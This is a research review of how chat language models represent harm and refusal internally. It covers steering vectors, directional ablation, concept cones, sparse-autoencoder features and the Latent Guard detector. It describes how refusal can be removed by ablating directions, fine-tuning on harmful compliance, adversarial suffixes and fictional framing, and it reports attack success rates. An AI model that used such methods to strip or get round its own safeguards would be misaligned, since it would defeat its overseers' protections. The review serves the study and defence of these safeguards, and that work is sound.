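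The researchers therefore designed a task in which a model has to agree in order to say that a request is harmful. After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. One harmless request asks how to kill the lights in a room. The correct answer is "No", a word that would normally signal a refusal.

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model begin to answer "Certainly", as if killing the lights were dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left its answer at "No". For harmful requests, where "Certainly" is the correct answer, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

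This counts as causal evidence because the prompt stayed the same and only the added vector changed. If both vectors made the model treat requests as more harmful, both should have produced "Certainly". An unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, since a vector with no effect would give the same result. But subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce the wrong answer, "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards or away from saying no, whatever the question.

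However, some of the difference could come from where Zhao and colleagues added the vectors. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because adding the refusal direction to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect. They also had to word the question differently for some models, which sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

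A later replication gave mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered two models along a harm direction. This flipped 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it flipped 23% at first, but in a controlled comparison with a random direction of the same length, the harm direction flipped none and pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama models.

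Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction differs between categories of risk. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the inversion test, subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to every request in the hate, harassment and violence category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of those requests, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52%. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average over several kinds of harm that the model represents somewhat differently.

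### Fine-tuning and the Latent Guard detector

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, training it to stop refusing could leave the harm representation intact. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training set, but their harm scores on those requests, measured at the last instruction token, barely changed, even with 400 examples.

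Fine-tuning also left much of the refusal representation in place. Zhao and colleagues took the harmful requests that the fine-tuned models had begun to answer and computed the direction from harmless requests to these at the last template token. Adding this direction to harmless requests still caused refusals, though the effect was slightly weaker after more training. This fine-tuning attack seems to have changed how the models responded without erasing the internal differences between the two kinds of request. The attack was narrow, and more extensive training might have a larger effect.

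A detector called Latent Guard averages the harm score s over all layers at the last instruction token and flags a request if the result is positive. The two averages used to compute s come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The chat model computes the activations anyway, so the detector needs no second model and finishes before the reply begins.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's separate safety classifier, on prompts that the chat models had handled wrongly. Each cell gives Llama Guard 3's accuracy in per cent, then Latent Guard's.

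| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| Harmful, with persuasive wording | 0.0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 76.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Harmful, answered with no jailbreak | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |
| Harmless, but the model refused | 84.4 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |

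Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gains were on persuasive wording, where Llama Guard 3 missed nearly everything. Latent Guard did worse on data unlike its 200 examples. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the version built on Qwen2 recognized 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a small number of examples from the same dataset raised this to 94.1%.

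Mishra and colleagues got much less favourable results when they tested Latent Guard on 2,248 prompts. Most were reworded harmful requests, and the rest were harmless requests that sounded alarming or used jailbreak-style framing. Latent Guard's median AUC was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple classifier based only on which words and word pairs a prompt contains reached 0.75 with more training examples, while giving Latent Guard 20 times more data barely helped. Llama Guard 3 did better than Latent Guard in all 15 models.

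The two groups disagree partly because they measured success differently. Each row of the table above contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a detector that flags prompts readily will score well on the harmful rows. Mishra and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged as many harmless prompts as the chat model refused. Latent Guard then caught 23% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 40%, while the models themselves refused 32%.

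The same calculation at the last template token caught 44%, more than the models refused. But the score at that position follows the model's decision, so it is a poor independent check on it. Much of the gain also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals, which was by searching for stock phrases. When they audited 135 replies to harmful requests where the reply contained none of these phrases, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words. Detection of disguised requests is therefore weaker at the position that gives an independent signal of harm.

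### What adversarial suffixes suppress

The distinction between harm and refusal may also resolve a conflict about jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran each request unaltered, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, then measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

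The activations' similarity to the refusal direction was high for unaltered harmful requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction, found by projecting each head's output onto it, normally attend to the instruction, where the harmful content is. With the adversarial suffix, their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution fell sharply. Presumably, less information about the harmful request then reached the end of the prompt, where the reply begins.

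Zou and colleagues had found almost the opposite in Vicuna in 2023. A suffix stopped most refusals, but their harmfulness direction still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues noted the contrast. The two results are compatible if a suffix can weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal mostly intact.

Zhao and colleagues measured both signals on the same jailbreak prompts, and their results partly support this. With adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates, the refusal score usually became negative, while the harm score stayed high in some cases. Latent Guard, which uses only the harm score, flagged 91% to 100% of the suffix prompts. The two original studies used different models, suffixes and directions, so other explanations remain possible.

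Persuasive wording sometimes made the harm score negative too, so the model's activations resembled those for harmless requests even at the last instruction token. A detector that depends on the harm signal can therefore catch a suffix but may miss a persuasive argument. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence that ties the harm and refusal directions together, also reports that different classes of attack occupy separate regions when plotted by harmfulness and refusal. It found that the two directions were distinct in five model families.

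### Separate features for harm and refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for separate harm and refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, rather than comparing two token positions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent each activation using a few of many thousands of features, which researchers can inspect and change separately.

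One study took seven categories of harmful request and, for each, found a small set of features with a large effect on refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set, and the study called these refusal features. It called the features specific to particular categories harm features. Suppressing the refusal features made the models answer far more harmful requests than suppressing the harm features did.

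They then tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing sets of random features 100 times larger reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The models therefore seem to compute refusal partly from harm, with features for particular dangers activating on words in the request and then activating refusal features at the template tokens.

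The feature labels are less certain than the causal order. A feature that appears for every category of harm could represent harm in general, although Yeo and colleagues report that the shared features relate to ideas such as compliance and approval. They also searched only the features closest to the refusal direction, so they may have missed harm features that point in other directions.

Their analysis of jailbreaks shows that the separation between harm and refusal also varies between models. They compared harmful requests disguised in harmless-sounding wording with plainly worded versions. When the disguise succeeded, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. The harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less active in Llama. The disguise therefore mainly affected refusal in Llama, which resembles the suffix results, but also weakened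 much of the harm signal in Gemma.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives a similar account of a multilingual model, layer by layer. Harmful and harmless requests were most distinct at layer 9, but the change in activations that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers and stayed nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. A model with this structure could detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse more often in some of them. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, also split the single direction into one for detecting harm and one for carrying out the refusal. Their attack based on this split succeeded more often than prominent earlier attacks.

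### What ablation removes

Most of this evidence suggests that ablation stops a model from refusing but leaves much of its ability to recognize harm. Mishra and colleagues tested four kinds of refusal direction at the last template token, including one computed much as Arditi and colleagues computed theirs. On the reworded prompts, these directions gave a Π of 0.44 to 0.48, almost as high as the 0.49 for the probability that a reply would open with a refusal phrase. A projection onto such a direction therefore closely follows each model's own decisions.

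The behaviour of ablated models fits this reading. The ablated Llama 3 8B still identified harmful requests as ones to reject, and a system prompt that stressed safety still prevented most harmful replies from ablated Llama 2 models. Both results would be hard to explain if the models could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The direction may still carry some information about harm. Base models rarely refuse, yet Arditi and colleagues found that their activations on harmful requests already pointed along the chat model's refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson found a much weaker link in OLMo-3 7B. The difference in means in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The results may differ because the studies used different models or made different comparisons. A base model's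 activations on harmful and harmless requests can separate along the chat model's direction even if that is not the main way they differ.

Reblitz-Richardson also asked ablated models to judge whether scenarios were morally right or wrong. In OLMo-3, ablation lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero and barely changed the judgement score, from 0.75 to 0.73. But OLMo-3 refused few requests, so it had little refusal to remove. In Llama 3.1 8B, which refuses much more often, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.75. Judging moral scenarios is a broader task than recognizing a harmful request, but the drop shows that removing refusal from at least one widely used model also removes some of its ability to judge right and wrong.

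## Is there one refusal direction or many?

Arditi and colleagues showed that changing activations along one direction is enough to switch refusal off or on in many chat models. This does not show that only one direction has this effect, or that a single number computed along that direction normally determines whether the model refuses, though readers often infer both. A model could contain a hundred directions that each control refusal, and an experiment that tests one direction per model would not reveal the others.

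Developers who monitor or reinforce a single direction cover the whole refusal mechanism if no other direction controls refusal, but leave the other directions exposed if there are many.

### Where zero lies

Directional ablation assumes that a projection of zero onto the refusal direction means "no refusal". *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that this assumption has no general justification. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, such as 3x + 2. If refusal depends on the projection in this way, the projection that corresponds to "no refusal" could lie anywhere along the direction.

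In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful and harmless averages had projections of 7 and 2, so zero was close to the harmless average. Suppose instead that they were 47 and 42. The difference in means would be the same, but ablation would move activations by more than 40 units, taking them far outside the range that text normally produces.

Marshall and colleagues correct for this by returning the activation to the harmless average instead of to zero. In the notation used earlier, where ν is the harmless average and r is the difference in means, their method is

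x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀν + αr

The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and r̂r̂ᵀν adds back the average harmless prompt's component along r̂. The number α sets how far to move from there towards the harmful average. In the example, every prompt ends up with a projection of 2 when α = 0 and 7 when α = 1. With plain activation addition, the result depends on the prompt, because the harmless average would move from 2 to 7 but the harmful average would move from 7 to 12.

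Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models. In Llama 3 8B, the corrected method made the model answer both harmful and harmless prompts at about α = 0 and refuse both at about α = 1, though values slightly outside that range worked better. The results were more striking in a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a summary of the text forward from token to token instead of using attention. Ordinary ablation made it produce strings of digits and word fragments, but with the corrected zero point it wrote coherent text and no longer refused. When they inspected the activations, they found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

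A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model has no single refusal direction, because the researchers may have moved the activations to the wrong place. Ablation probably worked so cleanly on the 13 models of 2024 because their average activations on harmless prompts happened to lie near zero along that direction. But the correction did not give complete control, and a more thorough method for erasing a concept from the activations often gave worse results. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their steering vector may be flawed, or that ablation does not fully erase the information.

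### Eleven reasons to decline

Arditi and colleagues found their direction using harmful requests, but chat models may also decline because they can't hear a recording they were asked to transcribe, or because the user left out information they need. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

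Seven of the 11 sets of prompts concern harmful or sensitive content, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice the model is not qualified to give. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each set, Joad and colleagues took the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that a model should decline and on 32 harmless ones.

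In Gemma, the cosine similarity between any two of the 11 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reached 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, and fell to about 0 between incomplete requests and a set of harmful requests with harmless lookalikes. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so most of the directions are related but clearly different. The differences are not due to sampling error, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95. The directions fell into two clusters, one for harmful or sensitive content and one for the four kinds of request that the model could not sensibly answer.

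Refusals of harmless requests also seem to differ from refusals of harmful ones. Joad and colleagues computed a direction by comparing harmless requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered. Its similarity to the direction from refused harmful requests was only 0.10 in one test and 0.39 in another, although the new direction was less stable than the others. Both sets of requests were harmless, so the low similarity fits the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

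### One trade-off from different directions

These directions looked much more alike when used to steer the model. Joad and colleagues built a test set of 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and chose them so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, counting refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones as correct. They then added each direction in turn and had the WildGuard classifier label the replies.

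With strong steering, adding any of the directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Accuracy stayed at about 50% because refusing was correct only for the harmful prompts. Most directions had the same effect in the other two models. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates close to where they started, at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones.

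At lower strengths, the directions differed more. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts that Gemma refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

| Source of the direction | Weak steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 97 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 99 / 96 |
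| General safety set | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |

In every row, steering strongly enough to gain the last few percentage points of harmful refusal made the model refuse most harmless requests. This happened sooner with the directions for harmful content than with the others. Only the trend is reliable, since the baseline for these runs is unclear. With weak steering, Gemma refused far fewer than half of the harmless prompts, and the Llama model in the same series refused 44% of harmful and 26% of harmless prompts with no steering.

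The choice of direction had a larger effect on how the models refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction from requests that treat it as a person, it cited its own nature or limits in all 25 refusals they examined. For example, it said it was not capable of stealing money from an old lady. With the direction for professional advice, it cited safety or ethics in every refusal, and with the direction for incomplete requests, it said the request was unclear in 76% of refusals. The pattern was weaker in the other models. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced mostly safety refusals in Qwen, and safety was also the most common reason in Llama.

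The refusal styles could come from the topics of the prompts rather than the reasons for declining. To check this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the 32 prompts used to compute a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. They then recomputed the direction and steered Gemma with it. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the style by only 4 to 7 replies out of 50, which could be chance, and two had no measurable effect. So topic does not fully determine the style, but only one of the six tests shows this clearly.

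### Conflicting ablation results

Joad and colleagues' ablation results appear to contradict each other. In one test, ablating a safety direction cut Gemma's refusal rate to between 0% and 15% in the seven harmful-content categories, on requests that the model had always refused before. In the four other categories, the rate stayed between 34% and 45%. But in the paper's main summary, ablating the direction from the general safety set reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 14.1% of Llama's and 12.5% of Qwen's.

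The two tests used different prompts and almost certainly different directions. For the main summary, Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from all 11 categories, excluded any used to compute a direction, and kept those that each model refused. They did not specify which prompts produced the safety direction in the other test. But their appendix includes a direction computed from a different selection of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, taken from the same safety dataset as the direction that did so badly. This curated direction reversed 75.8% of Gemma's refusals on the pooled test. It reversed 95.7% in the harmful-content categories and 25.0% in the others, which is much the same pattern as in the test where refusals nearly disappeared.

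The table gives the percentage of refusals that each kind of direction reversed on the pooled test.

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety category | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Even mixture of all 11 categories, average of five draws | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Even mixture of all 11 categories, best of five draws | 63.8 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
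| Curated safety prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

The paper's main summary says that directions from an even mixture of the 11 categories reversed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma, and presents this as evidence of a shared refusal core. According to the appendix, these figures came from other directions. Qwen's came from the curated safety prompts, and Llama's and Gemma's came from the best of five draws that used a different way of choosing prompts across categories. Even mixtures did worse, and their results depended heavily on the draw. In Qwen, five draws made in the same way reversed between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals.

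The corrected figures weaken the argument from mixing. Mixing categories often helped, but in every model the curated prompts, which came from a single safety dataset, did better than the best equal mixture. A direction from a single category could also transfer well. In Qwen, the direction from harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes reversed 73.5% of refusals according to the main summary and 91.8% according to the appendix.

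One reason a direction can work for steering but fail for ablation is that it may only partly align with the direction that refusals depend on. Suppose refusals depend on a direction u, and a category's direction d has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with u. Adding a vector of length 10 along d raises the projection onto u by 10 × 0.5 = 5, and doubling the length raises it by 10. Ablation only removes the component along d, so it can't be strengthened this way. For an activation of length 10 along u, ablating d leaves a projection onto u of 10 × (1 − 0.5²) = 7.5, which is three quarters of the refusal signal. Directions that have similar effects under strong steering can therefore have different effects under ablation.

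Arditi and colleagues also picked each direction from candidates at many layers and tokens, while Joad and colleagues mostly computed theirs at one fixed place. A direction computed from a single set of prompts may therefore transfer poorly only because that set gave a poor estimate. One well-chosen direction still reversed most refusals of harmful content in all three models. It was less effective on other kinds of refusal, especially in Gemma, where even the best direction reversed only 40.6% of those in the four non-content categories.

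### Concept cones

The difference in means gives only one direction for each pair of prompt sets, so it is a poor way to find out whether others exist. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for any direction with the effects expected of a refusal direction. They tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

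One study defined a refusal direction by two properties. Adding more of it should steadily increase the probability that the model refuses. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests it had refused, without changing its replies to harmless ones. The researchers then used an optimization method to adjust a random direction until it met both criteria as closely as possible.

Ablating the optimized directions removed about as many refusals as ablating the difference in means, with fewer side effects. In 2024, every ablated model had lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. On that benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B scored 70.8% unaltered, 63.3% with the difference in means ablated and 67.9% with the optimized direction ablated. Across all seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller with the optimized directions, though every model still lost some accuracy. This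 supports Arditi and colleagues' suspicion that a better method might find a direction that can be removed with fewer side effects.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It contains every combination of a few basis directions in which the weights are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

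The basis directions b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another, so none duplicates another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in that quarter should control refusal. The weights on the basis directions can't be negative because subtracting one would reduce refusal and work against the others.

Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and tested each cone by ablating 256 directions drawn at random from it. Refusal therefore has no unique direction in these models, because a cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many.

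However, as the cones gained dimensions, more of the directions sampled from them did little to prevent refusal. This happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions, and the largest Qwen2.5 model supported larger cones than the smallest. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a larger activation space has room for more distinct directions. An activation has 1,536 entries in the smallest of these Qwen2.5 models and 5,120 in the largest. But the Qwen2.5 comparison covers four sizes from one family, so it doesn't show how cones grow in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

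Different directions in a cone also seemed to affect different refusals. For each harmful request, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and counted the best result. They compared this with randomly sampling the same number of replies using a single direction. The cone did better when there were few attempts, but its advantage disappeared with many, because random variation in the replies was then enough to get past most refusals.

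A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it computes refusal in only one way. Suppose a model adds up two components of its activation and refuses if the total is above 4. A harmful request with the activation (3, 3) has a total of 6, so the model refuses. Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), with a total of 3, so the model answers. Ablating (0, 1) or any direction between the two has the same effect. This model has a two-dimensional concept cone, but its refusal depends on one number. Showing that there are several mechanisms requires testing whether the directions work independently.

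### Orthogonal directions that interact

Two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. Ablating one leaves an activation's projection onto the other unchanged at the point of ablation, but the projection can change in later layers, because they compute on the altered activation.

For example, suppose an activation has a projection of 2 onto a direction r and 4 onto an orthogonal direction v. The next layer subtracts 1 from the projection onto v and, if the result is positive, adds it to the projection onto r. Normally this adds 3, so the projection onto r becomes 5. If researchers ablate v first, the projection onto v is 0, so the layer adds nothing and the projection onto r stays at 2. Ablating v therefore reduces the projection onto r after that layer, even though v and r are orthogonal.

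In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each one and measured the other at every layer. Ablating either direction reduced the presence of the other in later layers. So although the two directions are at right angles, they act partly through the same computation.

They therefore defined a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if ablating one does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer considered:

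cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

This condition covers the indirect effects that orthogonality misses, because a change that later layers make would alter the cosine similarity.

With this requirement added, the search still found several refusal directions in the models tested. Each was approximately independent of the difference in means and of the directions found before it. Ablating any of them got past refusals significantly more often than ablating random directions. The effect weakened with each further direction, either because the extra constraints made the search harder or because a model has only a few independent directions.

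They then ablated several independent directions at once in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each direction added, which suggests that the directions are not just different views of one mechanism. With four directions, the rate passed that of ablating the difference in means, and further directions added less. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement, so removing more directions does not help unless they capture different things.

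An optimized direction might also be an artefact that no real input affects. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes that stopped refusals and weakened one of the independent directions. The suffixes greatly weakened that direction and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. So text can move activations along the direction, but this doesn't show that ordinary requests do, because the suffixes were made for that purpose.

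These results are the best evidence for several refusal mechanisms, but they have two gaps. First, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized every direction to produce the same target replies, which they generated by steering the model with the difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms. Second, they enforced independence only in the first 90% of the layers, because enforcing it near the output constrained the model too much. Directions that stay separate through most of the network could therefore still combine into one signal near the end. The joint ablation result is compatible with this, since removing both components in the adding-up example above lowers the total more than removing either one.

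### Secondary directions that feed a dominant one

There is some evidence that smaller signals feed into one dominant signal. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training changes Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the chat model further to refuse jailbreaks while still answering harmless requests, and the average harmfulness of its replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

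For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to the activations after it, then broke the change down into directions at right angles, ordered by size. The effective rank is the number of directions, counted from the largest, needed to account for a given share of the change. Each direction's share is proportional to the square of its size. If the sizes were 9, 3 and 1, the first direction would account for 81/91, or 89%, of the change, so the effective rank would be 1 for a threshold of 85% and 2 for a threshold of 95%.

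When Pan and colleagues trained the model on example refusals, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. When they instead trained it on preferred and rejected replies, the rank kept rising through the last layer. They attribute the difference to the second method encouraging more varied outputs. Safety training therefore does not always produce a single direction at the last layer.

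In each of the later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as the difference in means did, but in the earlier layers the difference in means did better. Some smaller directions also predicted refusal nearly as well, although they were almost at right angles to the difference in means. Pan and colleagues infer that the difference in means combines several safety-related directions into one.

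They then traced which parts of the input contributed to the smaller directions. In one example, the prompt gave the model the role of an unrestricted chatbot and presented a request about divisive online communities as part of a fictional study. One direction at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", and another responded to the chatbot's name. They estimated how much each direction contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25, using a score that is positive for directions that promote it and negative for those that suppress it. The score was 0.52 for layer 14's own dominant direction, 0.09 for the direction that responded to the chatbot's name and −0.11 for the one that responded to the fictional framing.

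In this example, several signals raise or lower a later refusal signal. A fictional setting lowers it, which may help explain why jailbreaks often use one. But the scores come from one prompt that the researchers wrote, and the method captures only what this extra training changed. If the model could already recognize harmful content, that ability would not appear among the directions.

Joad and colleagues propose a similar structure to explain why steering with their 11 directions had such similar effects. They ranked the features of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered. At each of three layers, 878 to 893 of the 16,384 features were among the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. They regard these as a shared core, and the features that only some categories use as a tail that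 sets the style and subject of the refusal. Adding the averaged directions of ten features per category was enough to reproduce the steering trade-off, while random features had much weaker effects.

The size of the core is less certain than its existence. So few features are active on any one prompt that a list of 1,000 is long, and some of the overlap may come from features that have little to do with refusal. The labels for individual features are also unstable. A language model described one feature as detecting requests with missing input when it was given examples from all the datasets, but as detecting requests for malware or private personal information when it was given only the crime prompts.

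The evidence supports only one of the three claims, the one that Arditi and colleagues tested. One direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests, provided that researchers choose it well and move the activation to a suitable point along it. The concept cones rule out the claim that only one direction can do this. Whether the model computes refusal along one direction is less clear, because it could combine several independent signals into a single late one, and no experiment described here has isolated such a signal. The evidence fits that possibility better than a single signal throughout, since at layer 14 the fictional framing and the chatbot's name still affected refusal along separate directions.

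## Does ablation show where refusal is located in the model?

Erasing the refusal direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse, so the direction appears to be where the model represents the decision to refuse. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes it as a bottleneck that every refusal passes through, whatever kind of harm the request involves.

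Ablation can show that a direction controls refusal, but not where the model works out whether to refuse. Suppose five components each add 1 to the projection onto the refusal direction when a request is harmful, and the model refuses if the total is above 3.5. Disabling any one component leaves a total of 4, so the model still refuses. Ablating the direction brings the total to 0, so the model answers. The direction controls refusal completely, but the model recognizes harmful requests in five separate places, and ablating the direction doesn't reveal how many there are or where they are. Arditi found a similar pattern in 2023, when disabling the six attention heads that contributed most to refusal did not stop it. Yeo and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) that traced features in earlier layers that activate the refusal direction, so at least some of the computation happens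 in those layers.

Refusal is local in activation space, where it occupies one dimension out of thousands, but ablation doesn't show whether it is local in the network. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, and the permanent version of the edit changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream. A 32-layer model such as Llama 3 8B has 65 of these matrices. One is the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into activations, and the others are two output matrices per layer, one for attention and one for the MLP. The edit removes only one direction from each.

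Adding the refusal direction is weaker evidence of where refusal is located than removing it, because a vector can cause refusal without being the signal that normally causes it. Joad and colleagues made models refuse almost everything by adding any one of 11 different directions.

### Where an edit works and where a model stores a fact

Researchers who study how models store facts have tested the link between editing and location more thoroughly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They located facts by causal tracing. In one example, the model reads that the Space Needle is in the city of, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for the Space Needle lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy text again, but restore the original MLP outputs at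 a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5, which would suggest that those layers hold much of the information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME edits early-to-middle layers because causal tracing effects were largest there on average. But across 652 facts, the tracing effect at a layer did not predict whether an edit there would succeed. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing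 effect raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that the edits worked almost everywhere. At layer 6 they achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the probability of the false answer, and more than 96% at the other layers tested, except the last. An edit at layer 6 could therefore succeed whether or not tracing placed the fact there, so its success is not evidence that the model stores the fact at that layer. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing results were related to editing success in the variant that most resembled causal tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

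These edits changed weights, while most work on refusal changes activations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests the same inference on activations. An earlier method had identified attention heads linked to truthfulness and steered the model by shifting their activations. With that method, the identified heads looked very different from 16 random heads. The researchers then searched for the best shift at each set of heads. The best shifts at the identified heads worked much better than the original method, but those at the random heads were often just as effective. So steering through the identified heads was not evidence that truthfulness was located in them.

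Refusal directions pass the simpler control, since ablating a random direction has little effect on refusal. Refusal therefore does not stop whenever researchers disturb the activations. But the truthfulness result shows why that control is not enough, because the random heads also did badly until the researchers optimized the edit. The closest equivalent for refusal is the optimized search by Wollschläger and colleagues, which found several other directions that control it. The difference-in-means direction controls refusal far better than a typical direction, but this does not show that refusal is located only there.

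### Which weights carry refusal

Component studies look for refusal in the weights instead. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes an influential early example by Wei and colleagues (2024), who removed neurons and parts of weight matrices to separate those that matter for safety from those that matter for general usefulness. The safety-critical regions made up about 3% of the parameters and about 2.5% of the ranks, the independent components that a weight matrix is built from. Safety and usefulness were easier to separate in MLP layers than in attention layers. Although 3% is a small share, it amounts to 210 million parameters in a model with 7 billion.

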